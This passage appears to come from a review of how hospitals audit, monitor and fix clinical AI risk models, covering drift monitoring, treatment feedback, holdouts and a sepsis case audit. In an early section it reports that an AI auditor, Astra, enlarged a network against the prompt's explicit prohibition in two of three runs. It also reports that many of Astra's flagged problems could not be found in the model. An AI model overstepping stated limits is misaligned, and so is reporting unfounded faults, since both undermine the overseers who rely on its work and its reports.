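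It also reported many other problems. Before the runs, Liu and Yang had written an automated check that tested each report by querying the model again. They expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 655 of the 1,089 checkable reports (60%) did. The last three columns of the table break down the failures.

| Reported problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Real but small | True for some patients | Not found |
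|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Misjudged group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were real steps that were too small to pass the check. The check required an average jump of at least 0.25 in the log-odds, enough to raise a 20% risk to 24%. The boosted trees and the boosting machine predict in steps by design, and Astra reported about 20 problems per run on them, compared with 1.5 on the logistic regressions. Astra often reported the small size it had measured, so many of these reports were accurate but of little use. Liu and Yang chose the categories for the failures after seeing the results, so the exact split is less reliable than the 60% figure.

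The reports of a wrong direction were much worse. At least 21 of the 22 that passed were the planted reversals, and more than half of the 113 reports described something Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model.

In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra listed the planted flaw first. That would help a hospital that already knew its model had a serious flaw. But Astra also reported problems in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those runs the first problem listed wasn't found in the model. A hospital should treat each report as a lead and have a program check it with further queries. This check doesn't require patient outcomes.

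A script that Liu and Yang wrote without a language model found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. But the script had advantages over Astra. Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for, gave the script a list of established risk factors, and had it measure problems the same way the check did. They had also revised it before the audits, after an earlier version found no planted group in a trial on simulated outcomes. Astra had to choose its own searches and supply its own medical knowledge.

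Neither result shows what would happen if nobody had announced the fault, as might be the case with a model that treats a missing blood test as a normal result. The flaws tested were also large. A shift of 0.3 in the log-odds for a small group could harm patients, yet it might go unnoticed among the hundreds of small steps that Astra reported.

### Formulas that imitate the model

Astra wrote formulas to reproduce the stroke models' outputs. Liu and Yang call these formulas surrogates. Each one adds up terms such as 0.03 × max(age − 70, 0), which contributes nothing to the log-odds up to age 70 and 0.3 at age 80. Other terms multiply two inputs and can represent an effect that appears only when both are present.

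Astra's surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for formulas fitted by an analyst. The analyst's formulas had only 42 terms, a third as many as Astra's typically had, and Astra's extra terms improved the fit only slightly. For the neural networks, Astra's predictions were off by 0.27 on average, slightly more than the 0.25 that counted as a problem in the check. A surrogate can suggest where to look, but the hospital should confirm any fault by testing the model itself.

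### Whether the weights help

In their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang also tested whether keeping a model's weights secret hampers an audit. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and hid a relationship in each, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. With a calculation tool, Astra recovered the relationship in all 27 runs in which it could see the weights and all 12 in which it could see only predictions. Without the tool, it missed the two-value relationship in two of three runs on a network with 3,457 weights, even though it could see the weights.

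Being able to run the networks therefore mattered more than having their weights. These networks had at most 38,401 weights and 20 inputs, so the result may not hold for a model that reads scans. For a risk score, though, a contract that forbids queries may be a greater obstacle than one that keeps the weights secret.

Repairing a network from the inside requires the weights, and Astra was much worse at this than at finding faults. It had the calculation tool when its edits shifted other patients' risks along with those of women farmers over 65. Without the tool, when asked for the same increase of 1.6 in the group's log-odds, it added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds in all three runs. This minimizes the largest error for any patient, because the group is 0.8 too low and everyone else is 0.8 too high, but it would turn a correct 20% risk into 36%. When the prompt specified how much error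 was acceptable, Astra enlarged the network in two of three runs, which the prompt had forbidden.

A hospital could avoid changing other patients' predicted risks by correcting the model's output instead of the model itself. A rule applied after the model can add 1.6 to the log-odds for women farmers over 65 and nothing to anyone else's, whereas a smooth network can't change abruptly at 65. Queries can identify the group, but the hospital would need patients' outcomes to confirm that 1.6 is the right amount.

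### Impossible patients and untested combinations

Changing one input at a time can produce a patient who couldn't exist. The stroke models have one input for whether the patient had a brain scan and another for whether the scan showed damage. Turning on the second while the first is off describes a patient who had no scan but whose scan showed damage. A strange prediction for that patient isn't evidence that the model makes errors on real patients.

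Cheon and colleagues deal with this by writing down which values can change and which must change together, then sampling only from the patients these rules allow. The results depend on the rules. Adding cancer raised predicted survival in more than half of their simulated liver patients aged 40 to 59 when only the cancer fields changed, but in about 10% when laboratory values also varied at random. The 12% they report for this age group comes from a stricter statistical test that combined three sets of rules. They recommend repeating a test under every plausible set of rules.

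Sampling can also miss rare faults. To be 95% confident that fewer than a share *τ* of the allowed changes cause a failure, a hospital needs at least

*n* = log(0.05)/log(1 − *τ*)

random queries with no failures. That is 299 queries for a share of 1% and about 30,000 for a share of one in 10,000. The stroke models have 21 yes-or-no inputs, which make about two million combinations before counting age or blood pressure. Many are impossible, but a fault confined to a few of the others could survive a long series of random queries. Testing combinations that are common among the hospital's own patients first would at least find the faults likely to affect most people.

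### Patterns that are true of the model but not of patients

An audit can describe a model correctly without showing whether the model is right. Liu and Yang also asked Astra to list relationships in the stroke models that a doctor wouldn't expect. Astra found 601 in the clean models. When Liu and Yang tested these on patients who had joined the trial later, 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A standard statistical search of the original patients' data produced 101 candidates, of which 28% held.

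Checking Astra's list against the original patients' data left 103 relationships, 33% of which held in the later patients. The same check raised the statistical search's figure to 30%, so the language model had no clear advantage. Astra's estimates of which relationships would hold only weakly predicted which ones did.

Most of the 601 surprising effects probably reflected noise in the training data, but some were real, and further queries to the model could not have shown which. A hospital therefore can't treat every surprising effect as an error to remove.

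## Monitoring a tool that changes the outcomes it predicts

Testing a model on chosen inputs shows how it behaves on the day of the test. Over the following years the hospital's patients, treatments and record systems will change, and the model's performance may drift even if nobody alters it. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring performance while clinicians act on the model's outputs. Their actions change the outcomes it predicts, so a model that works well can appear to be failing.

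### What to check each day and what has to wait

| Measure | When to check | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records with a missing input | Daily | A laboratory feed has failed or a form has changed |
| Distribution of scores | Daily | The patients, an input or the model has changed |
| Alert rate | Daily | The same, and staff may not be able to keep up |
| Share of alerts overruled, time to respond | Weekly | Staff trust the tool more or less than before |
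| Calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value, overall and by group | After outcomes arrive | The model's errors have changed |

The daily measures can show a problem long before anyone counts errors. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the Covid-19 pandemic and which had to be switched off for a time. In the 10,000-admission example, the same rise would take the hospital from about 36 alerts a week to 51. The normal weekly count would usually fall between 24 and 48, so staff would probably notice the rise within a week or two. They would still have to find out whether the model had gone wrong or the patients were sicker.

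Outcomes take longer to monitor. A hospital can't judge a prediction of 30-day readmission until the 30 days are over, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that the true diagnosis often arrives late or never. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a partial substitute for outcome data, used to monitor a commercial program that detects bleeding in the brain. A group of other models reads the same scan, and radiologists look more closely at cases where agreement is low. This requires neither a confirmed diagnosis nor access to the program's internals, but all the models could miss the same kind of bleed.

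A hospital may also use a second language model to judge a language-model assistant's answers, and the judge's scoring can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly re-running the judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already scored. Any change in the judge's scores on those cases comes from the judge. Clinicians also need to review new cases, including answers the judge rejected, because the fixed set can't show whether the judge still works well for current patients.

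### Setting the alarm

A control chart plots a measure over time, with a limit beyond which somebody has to investigate. A stricter limit reveals real problems sooner but causes more false alarms.

In the 10,000-admission example, the tool gives about 156 alerts a month, 20 of them correct. Suppose for now that the alerts don't affect who develops sepsis, and that the share of correct alerts falls from 13% to 8%. If the hospital investigates whenever a month has 11 or fewer correct alerts, it will notice the fall after two and a half months on average, but in a year when nothing has changed it has a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. If it investigates only when a month has seven or fewer, that chance drops below 1%, but the average time to notice the fall rises to 16 months.

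A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart usually finds small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the gaps between observed and expected outcomes instead of judging each month separately. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues designed one for clinical models in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022). After each patient, the chart totals the gaps from every earlier starting date and uses the largest total. To set the alarm limit, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes as if nothing had changed, and the hospital chooses a limit that only, say, 10% of the simulated charts ever cross.

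Feng and colleagues tried this on past records from San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm and began monitoring in December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, though the chart had started to climb in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, but the chart couldn't show which of these changes contributed to the alarm.

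Somebody therefore has to investigate, and the hospital should name that person before the first alarm. A data engineer can deal with a failed laboratory feed the same day, but a fall in calibration needs a statistician and a clinician. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the possible responses as review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal. At least one person on duty should have the authority to switch the tool off.

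Few hospitals seem to work this way. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample of American hospitals, 58.1% of which monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, mostly without continuous drift detection. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the American regulator. According to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), even the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since 2019, has only recently focused more on monitoring.

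### How often to retrain

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in a model that predicts which emergency patients at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, will be admitted. The researchers tested the model on five years of past visits under nine retraining schedules and once with no retraining. For each day, they added up the children's predicted probabilities of admission and compared the total with the number admitted, which averaged 38.

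| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily error, in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing. The expected calibration error was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without retraining.

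The unmaintained model became worse than its averages show. Between 2019 and 2024, its daily error grew from 2.7 beds to 10.6, while its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen a modest decline in a model that was badly underestimating demand. Most of the deterioration came after January 2022, when Covid-19 spread widely in Western Australia. The timing of retraining may therefore matter as much as its frequency, which would explain why the two-year schedule slightly outperformed the yearly one.

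Other models may need less attention. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that a Scottish national risk score was stable over three years. Retraining too often can make a model unstable, and every new version needs testing before use.

### Drift that affects some groups more than others

Maintaining a model for the whole population doesn't guarantee that it keeps working equally well for each group. Davis and colleagues studied 1.74 million operations on American veterans. Using cases from 2013, they trained three models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models through 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its calibration for the whole population worsened, which happened twice for deaths, six times for readmissions and four times for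 pneumonia.

The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three unmaintained models. Recalibration returned it almost to its original size for readmissions, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration raised accuracy in both groups, but the gap that had opened between them remained.

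The calibration gap between two groups can also shrink because the model is getting worse for one of them. The unmaintained pneumonia model stayed about as well calibrated for women but got worse for men, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration helped the men more and left a wider gap in the later years. Men made up 91% of the cases, so recalibrating on everyone mostly corrected the model for men. Davis and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and they tested many trends without adjusting for the number of tests.

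### When treatment makes a correct score look wrong

The Perth and veterans' studies used past records, so the predictions couldn't affect anyone's care. The Perth model is also meant for planning beds, not for deciding which children to admit. Retraining or recalibrating on recent outcomes is much more dangerous when the tool's alerts lead to treatment.

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating, and 200 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The alert threshold is 15%, so doctors treat all 1,000, and treatment halves the number who deteriorate to 100. The log records a predicted risk of 20% and an observed rate of 10%. The tool appears to predict double the true risk, although its prediction was accurate for these patients without treatment.

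If the hospital recalibrates to the observed outcomes, the next 1,000 such patients get a score of 10%. That is below the threshold, so no alert appears, nobody treats them, and 200 deteriorate instead of 100. The next recalibration would raise the score to 20% again. The hospital would alternate between treating these patients and leaving them untreated, and the latest data would seem to justify each change.

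If the amount of treatment depends on the score, repeatedly updating the model may make its scores stabilise, but not necessarily at values that lead to good treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% may prompt a milder treatment that leaves the risk at exactly 30%, so the score is accurate and stable while the patient remains undertreated.

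The usual performance measures go wrong too. Suppose the hospital also has 9,000 patients who got no alert, 180 of whom deteriorate.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 36% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 98% | 98% |

In simulations, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found that a tool's measured performance becomes inaccurate when the tool changes treatment. When a tool raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was wrong by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. They also simulated extra treatment in the data behind a published hospital model, and its AUROC fell sharply although the model had not changed. A tool that helps patients more can therefore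 appear more in need of replacement.

### Predictions that fulfil themselves

The opposite mistake is possible when doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients side effects, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts short survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so they go untreated, even though those tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

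Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived six months. Under the new policy, the patients with fast tumours go untreated and only 20 of them survive six months, so 20 more people die. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients it ranked lowest now do worse, and a control chart of the AUROC would show this as an improvement.

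A hospital has to know how doctors treated patients before the tool was introduced to interpret a change in its AUROC. A falling AUROC may mean that the treatment works if the tool directs it to high-risk patients who previously got none, and a rising AUROC may mean harm if the tool takes treatment away from patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these rules for a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

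They also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to those whose care changed. If an alert is meant to prevent deterioration, perfect agreement between its scores and outcomes is therefore a reason to ask whether anyone is acting on it.

### Learning from patients who went untreated

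To judge the score fairly, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened without the alert. It can start with the outcomes of the flagged patients who went untreated, since there are usually some. But if doctors treat 700 of 1,000 flagged patients and favour those who look ill, the 300 left untreated will tend to look less ill than the flagged group as a whole.

| Flagged patients | Number | Risk if untreated | Left untreated | Of those, deteriorate |
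|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 500 | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| Look well | 500 | 10% | 250 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20% | 300 | 40 |

Doctors leave mostly the healthier patients untreated, so only 13% of the untreated patients deteriorate, and the 20% score still looks too high. The AUROC among untreated patients would be misleading for the same reason.

Feng and colleagues showed that a hospital can still monitor calibration in untreated patients if either of two conditions holds. The first is that doctors' choices depend only on the score and on facts in the record. If the record notes who looked ill, the hospital can check each group separately and will find the expected rates of 30% and 10%. The second is that any bias from doctors' unrecorded impressions stays the same over time. The 13% then underestimates the risk but works as a baseline, and a rise to 18% would mean that the true risk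 had risen by five points. That conclusion would be wrong if the rate rose because doctors had begun to leave more of the ill-looking patients untreated, since the bias would have changed.

This method weakens as doctors come to trust the tool. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, charts were much slower to detect a change among the highest-risk patients when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, because hardly any of the affected patients were left in the data.

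Weighting by the probability of treatment recovers the overall figure from the same untreated patients. Ill-looking patients had a one in ten chance of going untreated, so each untreated one in the log counts as ten. Well-looking patients had an even chance, so each untreated one counts as two. The weighted total is 150 + 50 = 200 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, which is the correct 20%.

The weights are right only if the hospital has recorded everything that influenced the doctors' treatment decisions and has correctly estimated how often they treat each kind of patient. Each kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that many hospitals treat by a fixed rule, such as offering follow-up to everyone above a certain readmission score. That leaves no untreated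 flagged patients to weight. Even in the example, 150 of the 200 weighted deteriorations come from only 15 real patients.

Ansari and colleagues instead add back the events that treatment prevented. In the earlier example, treatment prevented 100 events among 1,000 flagged patients, so the hospital adds ten percentage points to the observed rate of 10% and gets 20%. The same correction brings the sensitivity back up from 36% to 53%. The method worked well in simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of how much the treatment helps. It also assumes that the tool affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

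One way to estimate the treatment's effect is to compare patients just below the threshold with patients just above it. Patients with scores of 14% and 16% are similar, but only those at 16% trigger an alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this comparison to models that keep updating and tests it in simulations. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and treatment may help the sickest patients more or less.

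### Measures that treatment affects less

A hospital can also track outcomes that alerts are unlikely to affect. The most convenient is the share of unflagged patients who deteriorate. If it rises from 2% to 3%, treatment prompted by alerts can't be the reason, and the tool may be missing more patients. But this measure won't reveal an increase in false alerts. It also fails if clinicians can see the scores and watch low-scoring patients less closely.

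For some tools, the hospital can use evidence that predates treatment, such as bacteria in a blood sample drawn before the first antibiotic, because antibiotics can't change that result. The alert can still affect who gets tested, so the hospital will find more infections among flagged patients partly because it tests more of them.

Deaths and other patient outcomes matter more than any of these measures, but they are hard to attribute to the tool. Mortality may fall because of the season or a new drug, and it may stay the same because staff ignore an accurate alert. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best evidence comes from a trial that gives the tool to a random selection of clinicians and not to the others. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* also prefers randomisation where it is feasible. Such a trial shows whether using the tool helps patients, which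 even perfect calibration can't establish.

### Withholding some alerts at random

A hospital can run a small silent trial during normal use by hiding the alerts for some randomly chosen patients. Those patients' outcomes show the risk that the score is meant to predict, and the hospital doesn't have to guess why doctors treated one patient and not another. The hospital has to keep staff from seeing the hidden scores elsewhere.

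Hiding alerts deprives some patients of a useful warning. Suppose that, without an alert, doctors would treat none of the 1,000 flagged patients. Hiding 100 of the alerts would lead to about 20 deteriorations instead of 10, and would measure the 20% risk to within about 8 percentage points. Hiding 400 would narrow the margin to 4 points but lead to 40 extra deteriorations. Ansari and colleagues object that once the tool has become part of standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives can be worse, because an update based on distorted outcomes affects everyone. In the example, the mistaken recalibration caused 100 extra deteriorations among the next 1,000 patients.

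A hospital that has already randomised patients can use data from both the treated and untreated groups to compare models. Chen and colleagues use the untreated group to estimate the risk for each kind of patient, then apply those estimates to the treated group. If 30% of ill-looking untreated patients deteriorate, each ill-looking treated patient counts as 0.3 of a deterioration and 0.7 of a patient who stayed well. They combine this with a second estimate, which starts from the treated patients' actual outcomes and removes the effect of treatment. In their tests, combining the two estimates was a more reliable way to choose the better of two models than using the untreated group alone.

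Randomising treatment doesn't always reveal a model's faults sooner. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a readmission model whose predictions led doctors to schedule follow-up appointments. Assigning appointments partly at random sped up detection when the risk of readmission with an appointment changed, but slowed it when the risk without one changed, because fewer patients were left without appointments. A monitoring chart that ignored treatment was the fastest method when risk changed for everyone, but among the slowest in other cases. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the fastest checked whether predictions had become too extreme in any of several patient groups. It worked about as well without randomisation, provided the record contained everything that had influenced the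 doctors' decisions.

The number of patients to hold out depends on how many will later benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated this number for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. In a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout was about 10,000, or 2.6%. Those women would still get aspirin if ordinary guidelines recommended it. The estimate relies partly on synthetic data because the original records weren't available.

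Under their simplest assumptions, the best holdout size grows only with the square root of the population. A hospital with 4,000 pregnancies over the same period would need to hold out about 1,000, a quarter of its patients. Few hospitals could justify that alone, but a hundred such hospitals using the same score could share a holdout of 10,000.

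## Investigating a harmful error and choosing a fix

Monitoring can show that a tool's error rate has changed, but often the first sign of a fault is a single patient harmed after the tool gets her case wrong. The hospital then has to find out whether the tool is making the same error with other patients and, if so, what to change.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure that a hospital can follow before or after an accident. They distinguish an error, which may happen only once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. The audit looks for failure modes in five steps:

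1. Define the task. Write down what the tool is for, which patients it covers and what staff do with its output.
2. Map the risks. Follow the data from the patient to the treatment decision, and list what could go wrong and what would happen to the patient. Score each possible failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to notice, then combine the scores into a "risk priority number".
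3. Collect the material, including earlier evaluations, a description of the training data, local cases with known outcomes and a way to run the model on new cases.
4. Test. Read through the errors for features they share, compare error rates between groups, and try altered or worst-case inputs.
5. Act on the results, write them up for users and the maker, and plan the next audit.

The risk priority number only ranks the risks, so that staff know which to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn against using it to measure safety or setting an acceptable level for it.

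They think that query access gives an auditor most of the benefit of having the model's code and weights. They also give the training data low priority, because a deep network can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still do badly in use.

### Ten errors on 400 hips

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied the audit to a neural network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. On 400 hips, half of them broken, its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and gave one false alarm. Comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing unusual.

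A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones and joints recurred. The team went back through the 400 images and found six hips with either a badly deformed joint or Paget's disease, which distorts the bone. The network was wrong on three of these six, compared with seven of the other 394 (1.8%). With so few cases, the true error rate for abnormal hips could be from about 12% to 88%, and the team defined the group only after seeing the errors. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring these cases and excluding them if the failure is confirmed.

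Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022) later planned to use the method to audit a skin-cancer triage tool at Birmingham's hospitals, and to interview staff about whether the audit helped them notice and report problems. Their protocol, also called *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, gives no results, so this use is harder to judge. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a similar cycle of testing and repair that did not use this audit. Outside testers found that the tool fell short of their accuracy requirements, and the developer spent a month adding training data and changing how the software prepared the images. A simpler problem, found in an earlier round, was that the tool marked suspicious areas in colour, which is hard to see on the monochrome monitors that radiologists use for mammograms.

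### A missed sepsis in a woman on beta-blockers

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* presents a constructed case in which a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling unwell, lethargic and slightly confused. Her vital signs are borderline. A triage tool rates her risk of sepsis as low, so senior doctors see other patients first, and several hours later she is in septic shock. Her beta-blockers had kept her pulse from rising as it usually does in sepsis. Because the vendor keeps the model secret, the investigators can't tell why it gave her confusion so little weight.

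The vignette states that the model gives the pulse a lot of weight, but real investigators would have to test that. Suppose they work at the hypothetical hospital with the sepsis alert, and that the hospital can query the model and has the records of 45,000 past admissions. All the figures in the rest of this example are invented.

The investigators start by saving the values that the tool received, along with its score, the alert threshold and the version number. They can't rely on the current chart, because staff may have corrected it since. They also ask the vendor to keep that version available, since an update could make the error impossible to reproduce. Then they run the saved values through the tool again, which should return the original score, here 6%. If it doesn't, the saved values are incomplete or the model has changed.

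Next they rule out a data fault by comparing the tool's inputs with the bedside monitor and the laboratory's records. The pulse might have been hours old or have come from another patient. Such faults can begin in equipment that people may not think of as part of the tool. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British screening programme in which the recall rate was 48.3% at the vendor's threshold for an AI tool, fell to 13.0% after local calibration, and then roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* followed 26 machines from one manufacturer and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time.

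The woman's data were correct, including her pulse of 84, so the investigators now change one input at a time. Her score rises from 6% to 10% at a pulse of 100 and to 18% at 115, which is above the alert threshold of 15%. Deleting the beta-blocker from her record leaves the score at 6%, so the model either ignores the drug or never receives it. Deleting her confusion lowers the score only to 5%, so the hospital knows that it counted for little, but not why.

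These queries show that a pulse of 115 would have set off an alert, but not that her pulse would have reached 115 without the drug or that the tool is missing other patients like her. To look for other missed patients, the hospital searches its past cases, leaving out her case because it prompted the search.

| Patients with sepsis | Number | Caught | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On beta-blockers | 300 | 135 | 165 | 45% |
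| Others | 1,500 | 975 | 525 | 65% |

The gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

### What the counts establish about the cause

The tool does badly with patients on beta-blockers, but the drug may not be the reason. These patients tend to be older and to have heart disease, and the tool might miss them for either reason. The hospital can check this by comparing patients with similar pulses. Among septic patients with a pulse of 90 or less, the tool caught 70 of 200 on beta-blockers and 105 of 300 others, or 35% of each. Above 90, it caught 65 of 100 on beta-blockers and 870 of 1,200 others (65% and 73%), a difference that could be chance. So the tool misses a larger share of patients on beta-blockers mainly because more of them have a slow pulse. This agrees with the results of the queries, and the two kinds of evidence are much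 stronger together than either alone.

The tool also missed 195 septic patients who had a slow pulse and took no beta-blocker. Their scores may still have been reasonable. In most people a slow pulse is evidence against sepsis, so even a well-calibrated tool will miss some septic patients who have one. The hospital compares predicted with observed risk to see whose scores are too low. Suppose that, among patients with a slow pulse and a score of about 2%, sepsis developed in 2% of those not taking beta-blockers and 4% of those taking them. Then the scores are too low only for the patients taking beta-blockers, so the fix should apply to them.

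The counts are weaker evidence about any one patient. If the tool had caught 65% of the septic patients on beta-blockers, it would have missed 105 of them instead of 165. Even if the drug explains the whole gap, it accounts for only 60 of the 165 misses, or 36%. The queries make the evidence stronger in the woman's case, but none of this shows that an earlier alert would have prevented her septic shock.

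According to the vignette, a patient harmed in this way should learn which findings drove the output, what the reasoning was in medical terms, and how often the tool is wrong about patients like her. The hospital can now identify the findings from its queries and the error rate from its counts. It can explain the reasoning only in part. It can tell her that a slow pulse kept her score down and that the model did not account for the drug that had slowed it.

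### Comparing the fixes

The 45,000 admissions include 5,700 patients who took beta-blockers and didn't have sepsis. The tool gave false alerts for 684 of them, out of 7,344 false alerts in total. The table shows how each fix would have changed the results over the four and a half years of records.

| Fix | Septic patients caught | False alerts | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the data feed | No change | No change | Staff time, wasted if the data were right |
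| Exclude patients on beta-blockers | −135 | −684 | Staff must screen them another way |
| Lower the threshold for these patients | +60 | +900 | Two thresholds to maintain |
| Add a rule: alert for any patient on beta-blockers with new confusion | +40 | +240 | Nurses must record confusion reliably |
| Retrain the model | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Needs the maker, and changes everyone's scores |
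| Withdraw the tool | −1,110 | −7,344 | Staff return to working without it |

Correcting the data feed is the best fix when the data are wrong, because it removes the error without a trade-off, but it does not help this patient.

Staff can exclude patients on beta-blockers only if they can identify them before the tool scores them, which a medication list allows. Liu and colleagues worry that exclusion could create a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review, recommends setting a minimum performance for every group in advance and not using the tool for any group that falls below it. None of the studies it covers had done so. A minimum sensitivity of 60% would exclude the patients on beta-blockers here, which would be a mistake if doctors recognised fewer of these cases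 in time without the tool. The hospital should therefore set the minimum by comparing care with and without the tool.

Lowering the threshold adds 15 false alerts for each extra case caught, compared with six for the confusion rule. The lower threshold catches 20 more patients than the rule but adds 660 more false alerts, or 33 for each additional patient. The rule is the better choice unless the hospital would accept 33 false alerts to catch one more case. It might, since the lower threshold's 900 extra false alerts over the whole period amount to only about four a week. The rule may also do worse on new patients, because the hospital designed it after one memorable patient and the rule's figures come from the same records used to design it.

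Setting separate thresholds can reduce the number of alerts. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that using one for each of three types of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

Retraining could work better than either local fix, because a model that takes the drug into account could learn that a pulse of 84 is less reassuring in someone on beta-blockers. Liu and colleagues suggest adding more examples of the kind of case the model gets wrong, giving the existing ones more weight, or simulating some. One hospital's 300 cases may be too few, but the maker could collect more from many hospitals. Meanwhile, the hospital could have its rule working within days.

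Withdrawing the tool makes sense if it is doing harm that no other fix can prevent. Switching it off suddenly can also do harm if staff have come to depend on it. Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on a "hard stop", a level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the tool. Staff then don't have to make that decision during an incident.

### Retesting after a fix or an update

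After every fix or vendor update, the hospital should run the same set of past cases through the new version of the model and compare its outputs with the old ones case by case. The set should include a random sample of ordinary patients as well as known failures such as the woman on beta-blockers. Comparing averages isn't enough, because a version that is better overall can be wrong about patients the old one got right.

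*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway. The AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The table shows how many cancers got the top score of 10.

| Cancers | Old version | Lost the top score | Gained it | New version |
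|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 11 | 58 | 689 |
| Found later, after screening had missed them (200) | 90 | 24 | 23 | 89 |

The total in the second row hardly changed, but 47 of the 200 cancers moved into or out of the top category. Of the 24 that lost the top score, two radiologists had each read 20 as normal, so the old version might have helped most in these cases. Some of those top scores may have been luck, since both versions gave a 10 to about one examination in ten.

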